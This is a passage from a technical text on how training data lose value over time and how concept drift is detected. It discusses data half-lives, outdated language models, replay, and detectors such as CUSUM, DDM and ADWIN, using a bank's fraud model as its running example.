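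If pattern B makes old data harmful, Huang and Wang's method deletes everything from before the change, so the learner has nothing from pattern A to reuse when A returns. Deleting the data saves memory and computing time, and it does no harm if old conditions never return. But the bank could avoid the loss by saving a copy of its current model before each deletion, since the model usually takes far less space than the data.

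The bank can put such copies to use simply with fixed share, by including each stored model as an expert alongside the one that is still learning. Even though current training uses none of the initial data, a model trained on that data then keeps a small minimum weight for years and regains influence within a few dozen informative cases if the conditions at launch return.

A stored model can make new errors when it is reused. Fraudsters who revive an old trick may use it on different merchants or for different amounts, and the model may also be restored by mistake, as happened with FLORA3's old rules. Treating the stored model as a starting point and training it further on new labels is safer. Keeping some of the old examples also helps, particularly rare ones like the 30 cloned-card frauds, because they can be used to train a new kind of model and are hard to recover from the old model's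 parameters.

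## How fast data has been measured to age

To measure how much value an old dataset has lost, a developer can train one model on it and another on current data, then test both on the same current examples.

### Equivalent fresh size

Equivalent fresh size expresses an old dataset's value as an amount of current data. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020), in *Time and the Value of Data*, introduced this measure and calculate it in three steps:

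1. They train a model on the old dataset and measure its loss on current test data.
2. They train other models on current datasets of increasing size and plot their losses on the same test data. This gives a learning curve.
3. They read off the curve how much current data gives the same loss as the old dataset.

If 100 MB of old text does as well as 80 MB of current text, its equivalent fresh size is 80 MB and its effectiveness is 80%.

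The measure has a surprising property, which is easiest to see with an average. Suppose someone has n old measurements with variance σ², and the true mean has since moved by b. The average of the old measurements has an expected squared error of σ²/n + b², while the average of m fresh ones has an error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = σ² / (σ²/n + b²)

As n grows, σ²/n vanishes and m approaches σ²/b². Unlimited old data are therefore worth only a finite number of fresh examples.

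Suppose the bank's fraud rate was 1.9% when it collected its old data and is now 2%. Then b is 0.001 and the variance of a fresh transaction is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Unlimited old data are therefore worth 19,600 fresh transactions, which the bank gathers in about 20 days. The bank's 10,000 initial transactions are worth about 6,800 fresh ones, and a million equally old transactions are worth about 19,200. If the old rate was 1%, unlimited old data are worth only 196 fresh transactions, which the bank gathers in under five hours.

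Valavi and colleagues prove the general result for a model that learns a whole probability distribution. With unlimited old data, the model learns the old distribution perfectly, but its loss on current data exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the old distribution is from the current one. A model trained on enough fresh data does better, if it can represent the current distribution.

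Data therefore don't lose value at a single rate. In the example with a 1.9% rate, the 10,000 old transactions have lost 32% of their value and the million old transactions have lost 98%, although they are the same age. The smaller dataset loses less because it already has so much statistical error that a little drift error hardly matters.

Valavi and colleagues also conclude that keeping old data can put a firm at a disadvantage, which is true if the firm gives all its data equal weight. Suppose the bank has a million of these old transactions and 100,000 fresh ones. Pooled equally, they are worth only about 23,000 fresh transactions, so the bank would do much better to delete the old ones. But with the best possible weights, the equivalent sizes of the two sets add together, making the pool worth about 119,000 fresh transactions. Valavi and colleagues accept that weighting is better than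 deletion in principle, but they object that the best weights change as the dataset grows, so a firm would have to keep recalculating them on all its data.

### Half-lives of Reddit text

Valavi and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments written between 2006 and 2018 and split them by date, mostly into single months. They trained a 45-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word, using 1.25 million to 40 million words from each period, and tested the models on text from every other period. After seven to eight years, 100 MB of text was about as useful for training as 50 MB of current text.

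The loss rose over the years even for models trained and tested on the same month. The researchers attributed this to the growing variety of topics on Reddit, which made later text harder to predict. Tracking one model's loss over time would therefore have mistaken some of this difficulty for ageing. Equivalent fresh size avoids this mistake because the fresh models are tested on the same text.

The measure is less reliable for data that have barely aged. Learning curves flatten as datasets grow, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated size. An error of 0.1 in the loss changed the estimate by about 5 MB when the old text was worth 25 MB, but by about 50 MB at a lower loss, where the curve was flatter. Some datasets even appeared to be worth more than 100 MB. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a half-life of several years than about how much value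 text loses in its first year.

A companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), repeated the measurement for individual forums and fitted an exponential curve to each.

| Reddit forum | Half-life of 100 MB of text (years) |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
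| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| Baseball | 5.7 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The forum data covered only 2012 to 2018, so the figure of 169 years means only that there was almost no loss in six years. The exponential curve also smooths over uneven changes. Text about politics from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and reached its lowest point in February 2016, during the US presidential campaign. Hockey text gained and lost value with the seasons.

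The researchers suggest that basketball text ages faster than American football text because each team plays 82 games a season instead of 16, which produces more news. However, baseball text ages more slowly than basketball text even though baseball teams play 162 games. The researchers attribute this to baseball players' longer careers. That may be right, but with so few sports it is easy to find an explanation afterwards.

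### How often to retrain

A dataset with a half-life of h years retains a fraction 2^(−a/h) of its effectiveness after a years. A model trained on 100 MB of hockey text and not updated for a year would be about as good as one trained on 78 MB of current text. The figure is 92 MB for Reddit as a whole and more than 99 MB for history. Losing 22% of the data raises the standard error of an average by 13%.

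These figures apply only to 100 MB of data. A firm with more data should expect its model to lose a larger fraction of its value in the same time. Valavi and colleagues conclude that firms should retrain more often as they gather data faster.

The best interval also depends on what retraining costs. Suppose each retraining costs K, and each day of a model's age adds c to its daily losses. If the bank retrains every T days, its average daily cost is

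K/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). With a retraining cost of £5,000 and losses that grow by £10 a day, the bank should retrain about every 32 days. If losses grow four times as fast, it should retrain about every 16. The formula assumes steady ageing, so it would have served a model of political discussion badly in 2015.

According to Valavi and colleagues, Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that old search data improved search results, and Arnold and co-workers (2018) argued that more data did not improve advertising services. Valavi and colleagues explain both findings by the ageing of data, but the findings would look the same if these firms had so much data that more examples made little difference, whatever their age. A test to distinguish the two explanations would have to replace some of the old data with an equal amount of fresh data.

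### Language models that fall out of date

Early work on larger language models used a similar comparison, but reported the loss of accuracy instead of an equivalent amount of data. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) trained a 287-million-parameter model on text written up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. It compared this model with a control of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The comparison used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice between 20 equally likely words.

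| Text | Share of the control's data from the test period | Extra perplexity of the outdated model |
|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| A larger news collection | 34.8% | 16.0% |

The gap widened as the test text got further from the end of training. The widely quoted figure of 16% reflects more than how fast news ages, because the control for that collection had a much larger share of recent text to learn from. Lazaridou and colleagues give this as a reason for that collection's larger gap.

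Names and numbers aged fastest, and text about politics and sport aged faster than text about lifestyle. In the first news collection, the outdated model had a perplexity of 22 overall but 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". Perplexity was 695 on such a word's first appearance in an article and 76 on its second, if the first was still in the text available to the model.

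The outdated model could therefore handle some new information if the input contained it. In a reading comprehension test, where an accompanying article contained the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 answered questions about 2009 news as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009. But when models had to answer from memory who held various government posts in 2019, they were much less accurate if their training data ended earlier.

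Continuing to train on the incoming stream reduced perplexity on the newly common words from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the control after about a week's worth of data. However, the updates made the models worse on older text, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Updating the language model is not enough if the labels for a task are outdated. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled data from different periods for eight tasks, keeping the test sets fixed and the training sets roughly equal in size. When identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, the model lost an average of 7.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for each step in time between the training and test data. The loss was only 0.26 points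 per step for predicting the rating in a restaurant review, too little to distinguish from no change.

The politicians' tweets also show that a falling score can exaggerate the effect of the data's age. A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on 2015 tweets and 48.4 on 2020 tweets, a drop of 43 points. But a model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test. About 13 of the 43 points are therefore due to a harder test, and about 30 are due to the age of the labelled data.

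Some of the 30-point loss may be due to label shift rather than changes in the tweets themselves. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020.

Extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the outdated model's score only from 48.4 to 50.8. In another task, classifying terms in computer science papers, a model trained on labels from 1980 to 1999 scored 57.2 on papers from 2010 to 2016. Extra training on recent scientific text raised this to 66.8, but scientific text from 1980 to 1999 raised it to 66.4, so most of the gain came from the type of text rather than its date.

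The date of the initial training text can still matter when a model learns from scratch. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of a web dataset from different years, then fine-tuned them on labelled tasks. The models performed worse when the test data was older or newer than the web text, and substantial fine-tuning didn't remove the difference. A benchmark written in 2016 may therefore understate the abilities of a model trained on newer text.

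Longpre and colleagues also found that larger models suffered more from such mismatches. Lazaridou and colleagues had found that a model with 448 million parameters aged at about the same rate as one with 287 million. The two results may not conflict, because Longpre and colleagues compared models over a much wider range, from 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Both results suggest that larger models do not age more slowly.

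Outdated models also do worse outside language. *Wild-Time* (2022) covered six tasks in areas including news, healthcare and facial recognition, and found a large drop in performance on later data in every one. It tested 13 training methods, including continual learning and methods designed to find patterns that stay the same over time, but none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

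### Replaying old web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep a language model current without retraining it from scratch. They used 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month, then updated the models on each later month in turn.

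They compared three ways of choosing the text for each update:

- The model trains only on the new month.
- Half the text comes from the new month, and the rest comes equally from all earlier months.
- Every month so far contributes equally, so by the end the new month supplies less than 1% of the text.

The last two are forms of replay. Some months are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtracted the log-perplexity of a reference model trained on all 114 months. A score of 0.08 means perplexity is about 8% higher than the reference model's, and a negative score means it is lower. The table shows results for the larger models after 440 billion tokens in total. The test text is from about the same time as the latest training data, except in the second row.

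| Test text | New month only | Half replay | Equal months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages, current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| General web pages, earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

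On general web pages, half replay prevented most of the forgetting and made performance on the current month only slightly worse. Giving all months equal weight prevented slightly more forgetting but included too little new text. Without replay, the models forgot much of what they had learned from early web pages, even though the initial month supplied a quarter of all the tokens in these runs.

Replay helped with the programming library NumPy but hurt with another, PyTorch. NumPy dates from 1995 and features most prominently in the earlier web collections. PyTorch came out in 2016, so many of the replayed pages were written before it existed. Web pages collected before February 2016 were also the most useful for mathematics questions, for much the same reason that replay helped with NumPy. Old web pages can be better than new ones for some purposes because they contain more of the relevant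 material.

Li and colleagues also trained a new model from scratch about every two years, on all the months available by then. In total, this took 2.6 times as much computation as monthly updating. Monthly updates that used half replay and became gentler over the years almost matched the retrained models on earlier web pages (−0.002 against −0.003) and did better on the current month (0.016 against 0.037). Retraining from scratch remained better for mathematics questions and NumPy, so monthly updating with one fixed replay ratio does not fully replace it.

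Models seem to need less replay for facts than for general web text. On Wikipedia passages that had not changed, models updated without replay remained competitive. Their performance on a given month's passages often peaked years after they had trained on that month's web pages. Later pages often repeat old facts, so a model can relearn them without the original pages.

For some tasks, old data was nearly as useful as new data. Li and colleagues tested their models on 22 standard tasks of general knowledge and language understanding that were not tied to any date. The model trained only on pages from May 2013 scored 48.5 on average. The reference model, trained on twice as many tokens from all 114 months, scored 50.6, so eleven years of newer web pages added at most about two points.

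## Detecting drift when labels arrive

A half-life describes how data age on average, but a new fraud method can make a model outdated overnight. A drift detector is a statistical test that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when recent results no longer fit earlier ones. The bank can then retrain the model without waiting for the next scheduled date. The detectors in this section need true labels, unlike tests that examine only the inputs.

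### Turning mistakes into an alarm

When a label arrives, the bank can mark its earlier prediction as wrong (x = 1) or right (x = 0). If the source and the model stay the same and transactions are independent, these marks behave like tosses of a biased coin, with the error rate as the probability of a 1. Drift that harms the model raises that rate, so the test only has to monitor the average of the marks, whatever the type of classifier. However, it misses any drift that leaves the error rate unchanged.

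The oldest method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), comes from E. S. Page's 1954 work on industrial inspection. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − a)

Here μ₀ is the normal error rate and a is a small allowance for harmless variation. CUSUM raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold λ. Suppose the bank's classifier normally has an error rate of 5% and the allowance is 0.005. Each mistake adds 0.945 to Sₜ and each correct prediction subtracts 0.055. At the normal rate, the total loses 0.005 per transaction on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. If the error rate rises to 10%, the total gains 0.045 per transaction on average and soon crosses the threshold.

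A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. The table gives approximate averages for independent transactions.

| Threshold λ | Transactions from change to alarm | Transactions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 440 | 52,000 |
| 30 | 660 | 410,000 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 22 million |

At 1,000 transactions a day, the lowest threshold gives a false alarm about every five days and the highest about every 60 years. Raising the threshold is worthwhile because each increase of 10 adds about 220 transactions to the detection delay but makes false alarms roughly ten times as rare.

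The bank can detect the change sooner if it knows what size of change to expect. With an allowance of 0.022 and a threshold of about 17, false alarms are as rare as in the last row, but the alarm comes after about 570 transactions. When the old and new error rates are both known and the predictions are independent, CUSUM with the best allowance has the shortest worst-case delay possible for its false alarm rate. However, this setting is nearly useless against a smaller change. If the error rate rises from 5% to only 7%, the total still shrinks on average, so an alarm can come only by chance.

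CUSUM also fails if μ₀ is wrong. If the bank believes the normal error rate is 4% when it is really 5%, an allowance of 0.005 is too small to cover the difference. The total then rises steadily and crosses a threshold of 50 after about 10,000 transactions, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

The Page-Hinkley test avoids this problem by replacing μ₀ with x̄ᵢ, the average of all the marks up to step i:

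mₜ = sum of (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − a) for i = 1 to t

The test raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. With a fixed average, it would be identical to CUSUM. A running average removes the need to specify the normal error rate, but it also includes errors made after the change. If the change comes after only 500 transactions, the average rises to reflect the new error rate so quickly that, with an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, the expected total never reaches the threshold.

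### DDM and long histories

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004 by Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, uses the error rate over all predictions since the last reset. After i predictions, let pᵢ be that rate and

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

its standard error. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It then has two levels of alert:

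- It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, and begins to store examples.
- It declares drift when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3s_min, and trains a new model on the examples since the warning.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Suppose the classifier has made 10,000 predictions with an error rate of 5% when the rate jumps to 10%. Then s_min is 0.00218, and DDM declares drift when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches 0.0565. After m more predictions, the expected average is

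p = 0.05 + 0.05 × m/(10,000 + m)

After 960 predictions, p is 0.0544 and its standard error is 0.0022, which together just reach the drift level. If 100,000 predictions preceded the change, DDM needs about 2,840 more. The old results are so numerous that they dilute the new ones. A longer history also makes s_min smaller, which lowers the drift level, but this only partly compensates. For a long history of n predictions, the delay is approximately

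2√(n × p_min(1 − p_min)) / (rise in error rate)

The wait therefore grows with the square root of the amount of stable history, so if the bank has a hundred times as much, it waits about ten times as long.

The original experiments could hardly have revealed this weakness. Their artificial streams had only 1,000 examples before each change, and in several of them the change reversed every label. If error jumps from 5% to 95% after 1,000 examples, DDM detects the change within about 15 more. In these experiments, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9% on one problem, but made little difference to a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on most problems.

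DDM can also raise an alarm too easily at the start. A classifier with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 predictions. If that happens, p_min and s_min are both zero, and DDM treats the next mistake as drift. A designer can prevent this by making DDM wait for several hundred predictions before it starts testing.

DDM is also weak at detecting gradual drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, recommend a variant called EDDM for moderate, gradual changes. It counts the predictions between consecutive mistakes and declares drift when this distance falls well below its best level. They prefer DDM for sudden changes and warn that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

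### ADWIN

ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing) has no fixed starting point for its average. It keeps a window of recent marks and considers splitting it into an older part with n₀ marks and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a limit ε, ADWIN drops the older part. The limit comes from

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, n is the length of the window, σ² is the variance of the marks in it, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The n inside the logarithm allows for the fact that there are many possible splits to test. A faster version, ADWIN2, groups older marks into blocks of increasing size and tests only the splits between blocks, so it needs to store only about a hundred counts for a window of a million marks.

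In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proved bounds on the probability that ADWIN raises a false alarm or misses a change. If the true error rate is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shortens the window at a given step is at most δ. If the true average error rates on either side of some split in the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ.

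The first guarantee applies to each step, so with δ = 0.002 and 1,000 transactions a day, it allows an average of up to two false alarms a day. The actual rate should be far lower, because the proof uses conservative bounds. ADWIN also raises an alarm when the error rate falls, so a bank that resets its model at every alarm could discard a model that has improved.

The next table shows how the length of the stable period affects the expected delay when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. Page-Hinkley has an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, and ADWIN has δ = 0.002.

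| Predictions before the change | DDM | Page-Hinkley | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 | 2,500 | No alarm |
| 10,000 | 960 | 1,180 | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 2,840 | 1,120 | 1,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,800 | 1,110 | 1,280 |

Because the methods have different false alarm rates, the useful comparison is down each column rather than between columns. Page-Hinkley and ADWIN benefit from a longer history up to a point, because they need a reliable estimate of the old error rate. With only 1,000 old results, ADWIN can't reliably establish that a five-point difference is real, however many new results arrive. Only DDM becomes much slower as the history grows, because it is the only method that compares the old average with an average that still includes all the old results.

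All these methods can miss a serious change in a rare class. Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent and the classifier's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, say from 5% to 5.4%. With 100,000 earlier predictions, DDM would take about 61,000 transactions, or two months, to raise an alarm. If the bank ran DDM on the frauds alone, it would take about 68 frauds, or one week. Neither figure includes the time the bank waits for labels.

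### Two benchmarks and two rankings

Measuring a detector's delays and false alarms requires knowing when drift happened, which is rarely possible with real data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* solves this by adding artificial drift to seven real datasets, on subjects such as electricity prices, forest cover and gas sensors. The researchers first shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already contained. They then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of drift.

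The researchers introduced four kinds of drift: they made one class rarer, changed the label of one class, rearranged the input columns, or removed every example in which a chosen input was above its median. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of examples of the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of drifts detected). For each dataset, they tuned the 14 detectors on the other six.

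SEED and STEPD, two detectors that compare recent results with older ones, were the most consistent. ABCD, which also compares parts of an adaptive window, performed almost as well overall and raised fewer false alarms. The table shows F1 scores for sudden drift.

| Detector | Columns rearranged | Label changed | Class made rarer | Inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
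| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ABCD | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Even the best scores are low. When drift was gradual and changed a label, only 23% of SEED's alarms were correct. The GMA detector found nearly every drift, but at least 92% of its alarms were false. A version of ABCD that monitors only the inputs scored 0.98 when the columns were rearranged and zero when a label changed, as expected.

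DDM's long memory probably contributed to its poor results. In the three largest datasets, roughly 40,000 to 80,000 examples came before the change, and the deadline for detecting it was 2,500 examples afterward. With 80,000 earlier predictions, DDM would need about 2,500 more to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, provided no false alarm had reset it.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, reached a different ranking. They tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 streams, some synthetic and some from insect sensors with known dates of drift. Instead of an ordinary classifier, they used a simple one that divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. It forgets everything older than a fixed window, so its own reaction to drift is easy to understand. Their overall score is

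(share of drifts detected) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − delay as a share of the maximum)

and further alarms about a drift already detected don't count against a detector.

No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most drifts but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM were slow but raised few false alarms, and their overall scores were competitive. Gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift, as in the other benchmark.

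The rankings of drift detectors differ partly because the underlying classifiers differ. Iovine and colleagues show this on a synthetic stream with gradual drift. With naive Bayes, DDM went about 238,000 examples between false alarms and had the best combined score of three detectors. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, DDM went only about 1,400 examples and had the worst score, while CUSUM had the best. A detector monitors a model's mistakes, and while the model is still learning, its error rate also changes for reasons unrelated to drift.

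*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* concludes that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations, since it performed poorly even after tuning. That seems premature. Page-Hinkley's recall for sudden drift was at most 7%, so it hardly ever raised an alarm, and the settings tried may be partly responsible. In the usual software, Page-Hinkley multiplies its running total by a factor α at each step, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit is 10 when α is 0.9, but the lowest threshold tried was 30. Three of the six values of α could therefore never have produced an alarm, though the search would usually have included some workable settings.

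### Why accuracy is a poor score for detectors

Many studies evaluate drift detectors without known drift dates by resetting a classifier at every alarm and measuring its accuracy. This tests the whole system, but the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the alarms were correct.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) note in *The Window Dilemma* that detectors that raise more alarms tend to produce higher accuracy, up to a point. Each alarm makes the classifier retrain on recent data, which can help even if nothing has changed. Such retraining helps especially when successive labels are alike, a problem Žliobaitė examined in 2013 in a well-known electricity dataset. Bifet showed in 2017 that simple retraining schemes without a detector could do well on such streams.

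The electricity dataset records every half hour whether the price is above or below its average over the past day. Prices often stay high or low for hours, so a rule that always repeats the last label was right 84.8% of the time in Gower-Winter and colleagues' tests. Naive Bayes reached 76.3% without a drift detector, 82.4% with DDM and 82.3% with ADWIN. When they reset it every 60 examples, with no detector, it reached 86.3%. A classifier trained on only the last few hours mostly predicts the label common in those hours, so frequent resets make it behave much like the rule that repeats the last label.

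On a forest-cover dataset, repeating the last label was more accurate than every other method, at 91.4%. On a third dataset it was never right, because the same label never came twice in a row. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative to accuracy, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but on the electricity data, repeating the last label still had a higher kappa than naive Bayes with DDM (0.689 against 0.635).

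The same dataset was part of the original evidence for DDM. Gama and colleagues trained a decision tree on the examples that DDM selected and tested it on the final day. Its error rate was 10.4%, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. But that day has only 48 examples, one per half hour, so the trees made 5 and 9 mistakes. The final week is better evidence because it has seven times as many examples, and the gap there was smaller, with error rates of 19.9% and 23.5%.

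Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms need not give the most accurate predictions, because a slight drift may not justify discarding what the model has learned. A model with v = 10 and constants of 1, as before, has a statistical error of 0.01 after training on 100,000 transactions. If a sudden change adds a drift error of 0.01, its total error rises to 0.02. A model trained from scratch needs 25,000 new transactions to match that, so an immediate reset would leave the bank with a less accurate model for 25 days.

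### Is drift detection ill-posed?

*The Window Dilemma* makes the more basic objection that any window drawn from a changing source contains a mixture of distributions, so neither half shows what the source was like at one moment. The dilemma is which past examples to compare. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a measurement whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the window in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5. If the detector splits it near the end, the newer part describes the current source well, but the older part describes the starting point badly.

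They add that usually nobody can check whether an alarm on a real stream was correct. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that there was drift, since retraining can help for other reasons. An alarm also doesn't show what changed or what to do about it. They conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", and that a detector's output depends on how it selects examples and not necessarily on the source.

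ADWIN's guarantees answer part of this objection. In the example with the rising mean, the averages of the two parts differ by about 5 wherever the window is split. That is half the true change of 10, so the window understates the drift but doesn't hide it. If every example comes from the same distribution, the averages differ only by chance, and the false alarm guarantee limits how often such differences trigger an alarm. A bank can benefit from this limit without confirming each alarm.

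However, the objection is strongest against the guarantees' assumption that examples are independent. In the electricity data, the morning differs from the night every day. A detector with a window of a few hours would treat each morning as drift, while one with a window of several weeks would treat the daily cycle as part of a stable source. Neither is wrong, because the data alone don't determine which time scale matters. Whether the source has changed depends on whether the bank wants a model for the next hour or the next month.

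Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues that drift contradicts independence. If the source may have changed at an unknown time, the previous example is evidence about which source is active now, and so about the next example. This is true when the time of the change is random. In the proofs for ADWIN, however, that time is fixed but unknown, so the examples can be independent even if their distribution changes. Drift itself threatens ADWIN's guarantees less than the persistent similarity between neighbouring labels while the distribution is stable.

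ADWIN can correctly detect a rise in the error rate of a bank's model even when the source of the data hasn't changed, for example because the model was reset last week and is still learning. An alarm is therefore evidence that the model's performance has changed, but not proof of drift.

### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

Gower-Winter and colleagues also used 11 real datasets to compare resetting the classifier at each alarm with resetting it at fixed intervals, every 60 examples in most datasets. The table gives each method's median rank among the 22 methods tested, where lower is better.

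| Policy | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 17 | 13 |
| DDM alarms | 14 | 9 |
| ADWIN alarms | 16 | 12 |
| Fixed schedule | 12 | 13 |

Scheduled resets beat DDM on 9 of the 11 datasets with naive Bayes, but DDM won on 7 with the tree. A likely reason is that naive Bayes can learn something useful from 60 examples but a tree usually can't. On one of the insect datasets, the tree was right 60.5% of the time with DDM and 40.0% with scheduled resets. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the reset interval, which the researchers didn't tune and, in three datasets, chose to match a month or a season.

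The choice of model mattered more than either policy. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did much better when retrained on a schedule without a detector. The researchers compared two such forests with two online ones, one of which uses drift detection, and updated all four on the same schedule. A retrained forest was the most accurate on all 11 datasets, and on 8 of them it was the one retrained on all past data. The detectors ran with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap, but the result is strong evidence against discarding old data at every alarm.

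Which policy is cheaper depends on how the source changes. Suppose a sudden change occurs every 300 days on average and costs the bank £500 a day until it retrains, and each retraining costs £5,000. If the bank retrains at fixed intervals, the best interval is about 77 days, and the average cost, including losses before retraining, is £129 a day. If it uses CUSUM with a threshold of 50, it retrains about once per change and waits about a day for the alarm, so the average cost is £19 a day. Waiting another two weeks to gather new data raises that to £42 a day.

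The advantage disappears if the model gets worse at a steady rate. In the earlier example, where losses grew by £10 a day, the best policy was to retrain every 32 days. A perfect detector would also raise an alarm every 32 days, so it would save nothing, and a real one would sometimes be early or late. Khan and Sadaoui consider continuous updating useful for gradual changes, but note that it takes more computing time than retraining only after an alarm.

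When an alarm comes, the bank also has little data from the new source. With 10,000 earlier predictions, DDM would issue its warning after about 460 new ones and declare drift after 960, so the new model would train on only the 500 or so examples in between. With v = 10, its statistical error would be about 0.14, far more than the five-point rise that set off the alarm. It makes more sense to keep using the old model until a new one beats it on fresh data.

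Lu and colleagues build such a comparison into their algorithm. After an alarm, it runs three models for a while: the unchanged model, one adapted to the latest batch, and one adapted to the batch before. If the unchanged model does best, the algorithm treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold. If the model adapted to the earlier batch does best, the alarm was late and the algorithm lowers the threshold. On an airline flight dataset, this reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Frequent retraining clearly hurt accuracy here, unlike on the electricity data.

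They also claim to prove that a changing threshold is strictly better than a fixed one. Their theorem shows only that the best changing threshold is at least as good, which is true by definition because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. It doesn't show that an algorithm can find that threshold as the data arrive, so the evidence for their algorithm comes only from the experiments.

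Read prefers a model that adapts a little with every example, for instance by gradient descent. Such a model carries old knowledge over to new conditions and needs no detector. This suits incremental drift, where the previous model is still nearly right. After a sudden reversal of labels, old parameters may be a worse starting point than random ones. A bank that expects both kinds of change can update its model on a schedule and use a detector with a high threshold to trigger extra retraining after an abrupt change.

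## Detecting drift without labels and testing continuously

A detector that counts mistakes has nothing to count until labels arrive. The bank knows each payment's amount, merchant and hour immediately, though, so it can at least test whether the inputs have changed. Such tests have a limit that no amount of data removes. Suppose an input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule for its label changes:

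- before the change, y = x
- after the change, y = 1 − x

Only labels can reveal a pure concept change, in which the correct labels for the inputs change but the distribution of the inputs does not. A model calculates its predictions and confidence levels from the inputs alone, so their distributions also stay the same, even if it goes from always right to always wrong.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) found the same limit in about 590,000 real transactions with artificial drift. A combination of label-free monitors detected covariate shift every time, with or without concept change, but never detected concept change alone. Fraudsters have reason to cause this kind of change because they gain by making fraud look like ordinary payments. Testing the inputs is still worthwhile, since many real changes alter them too.

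### Comparing old inputs with new ones

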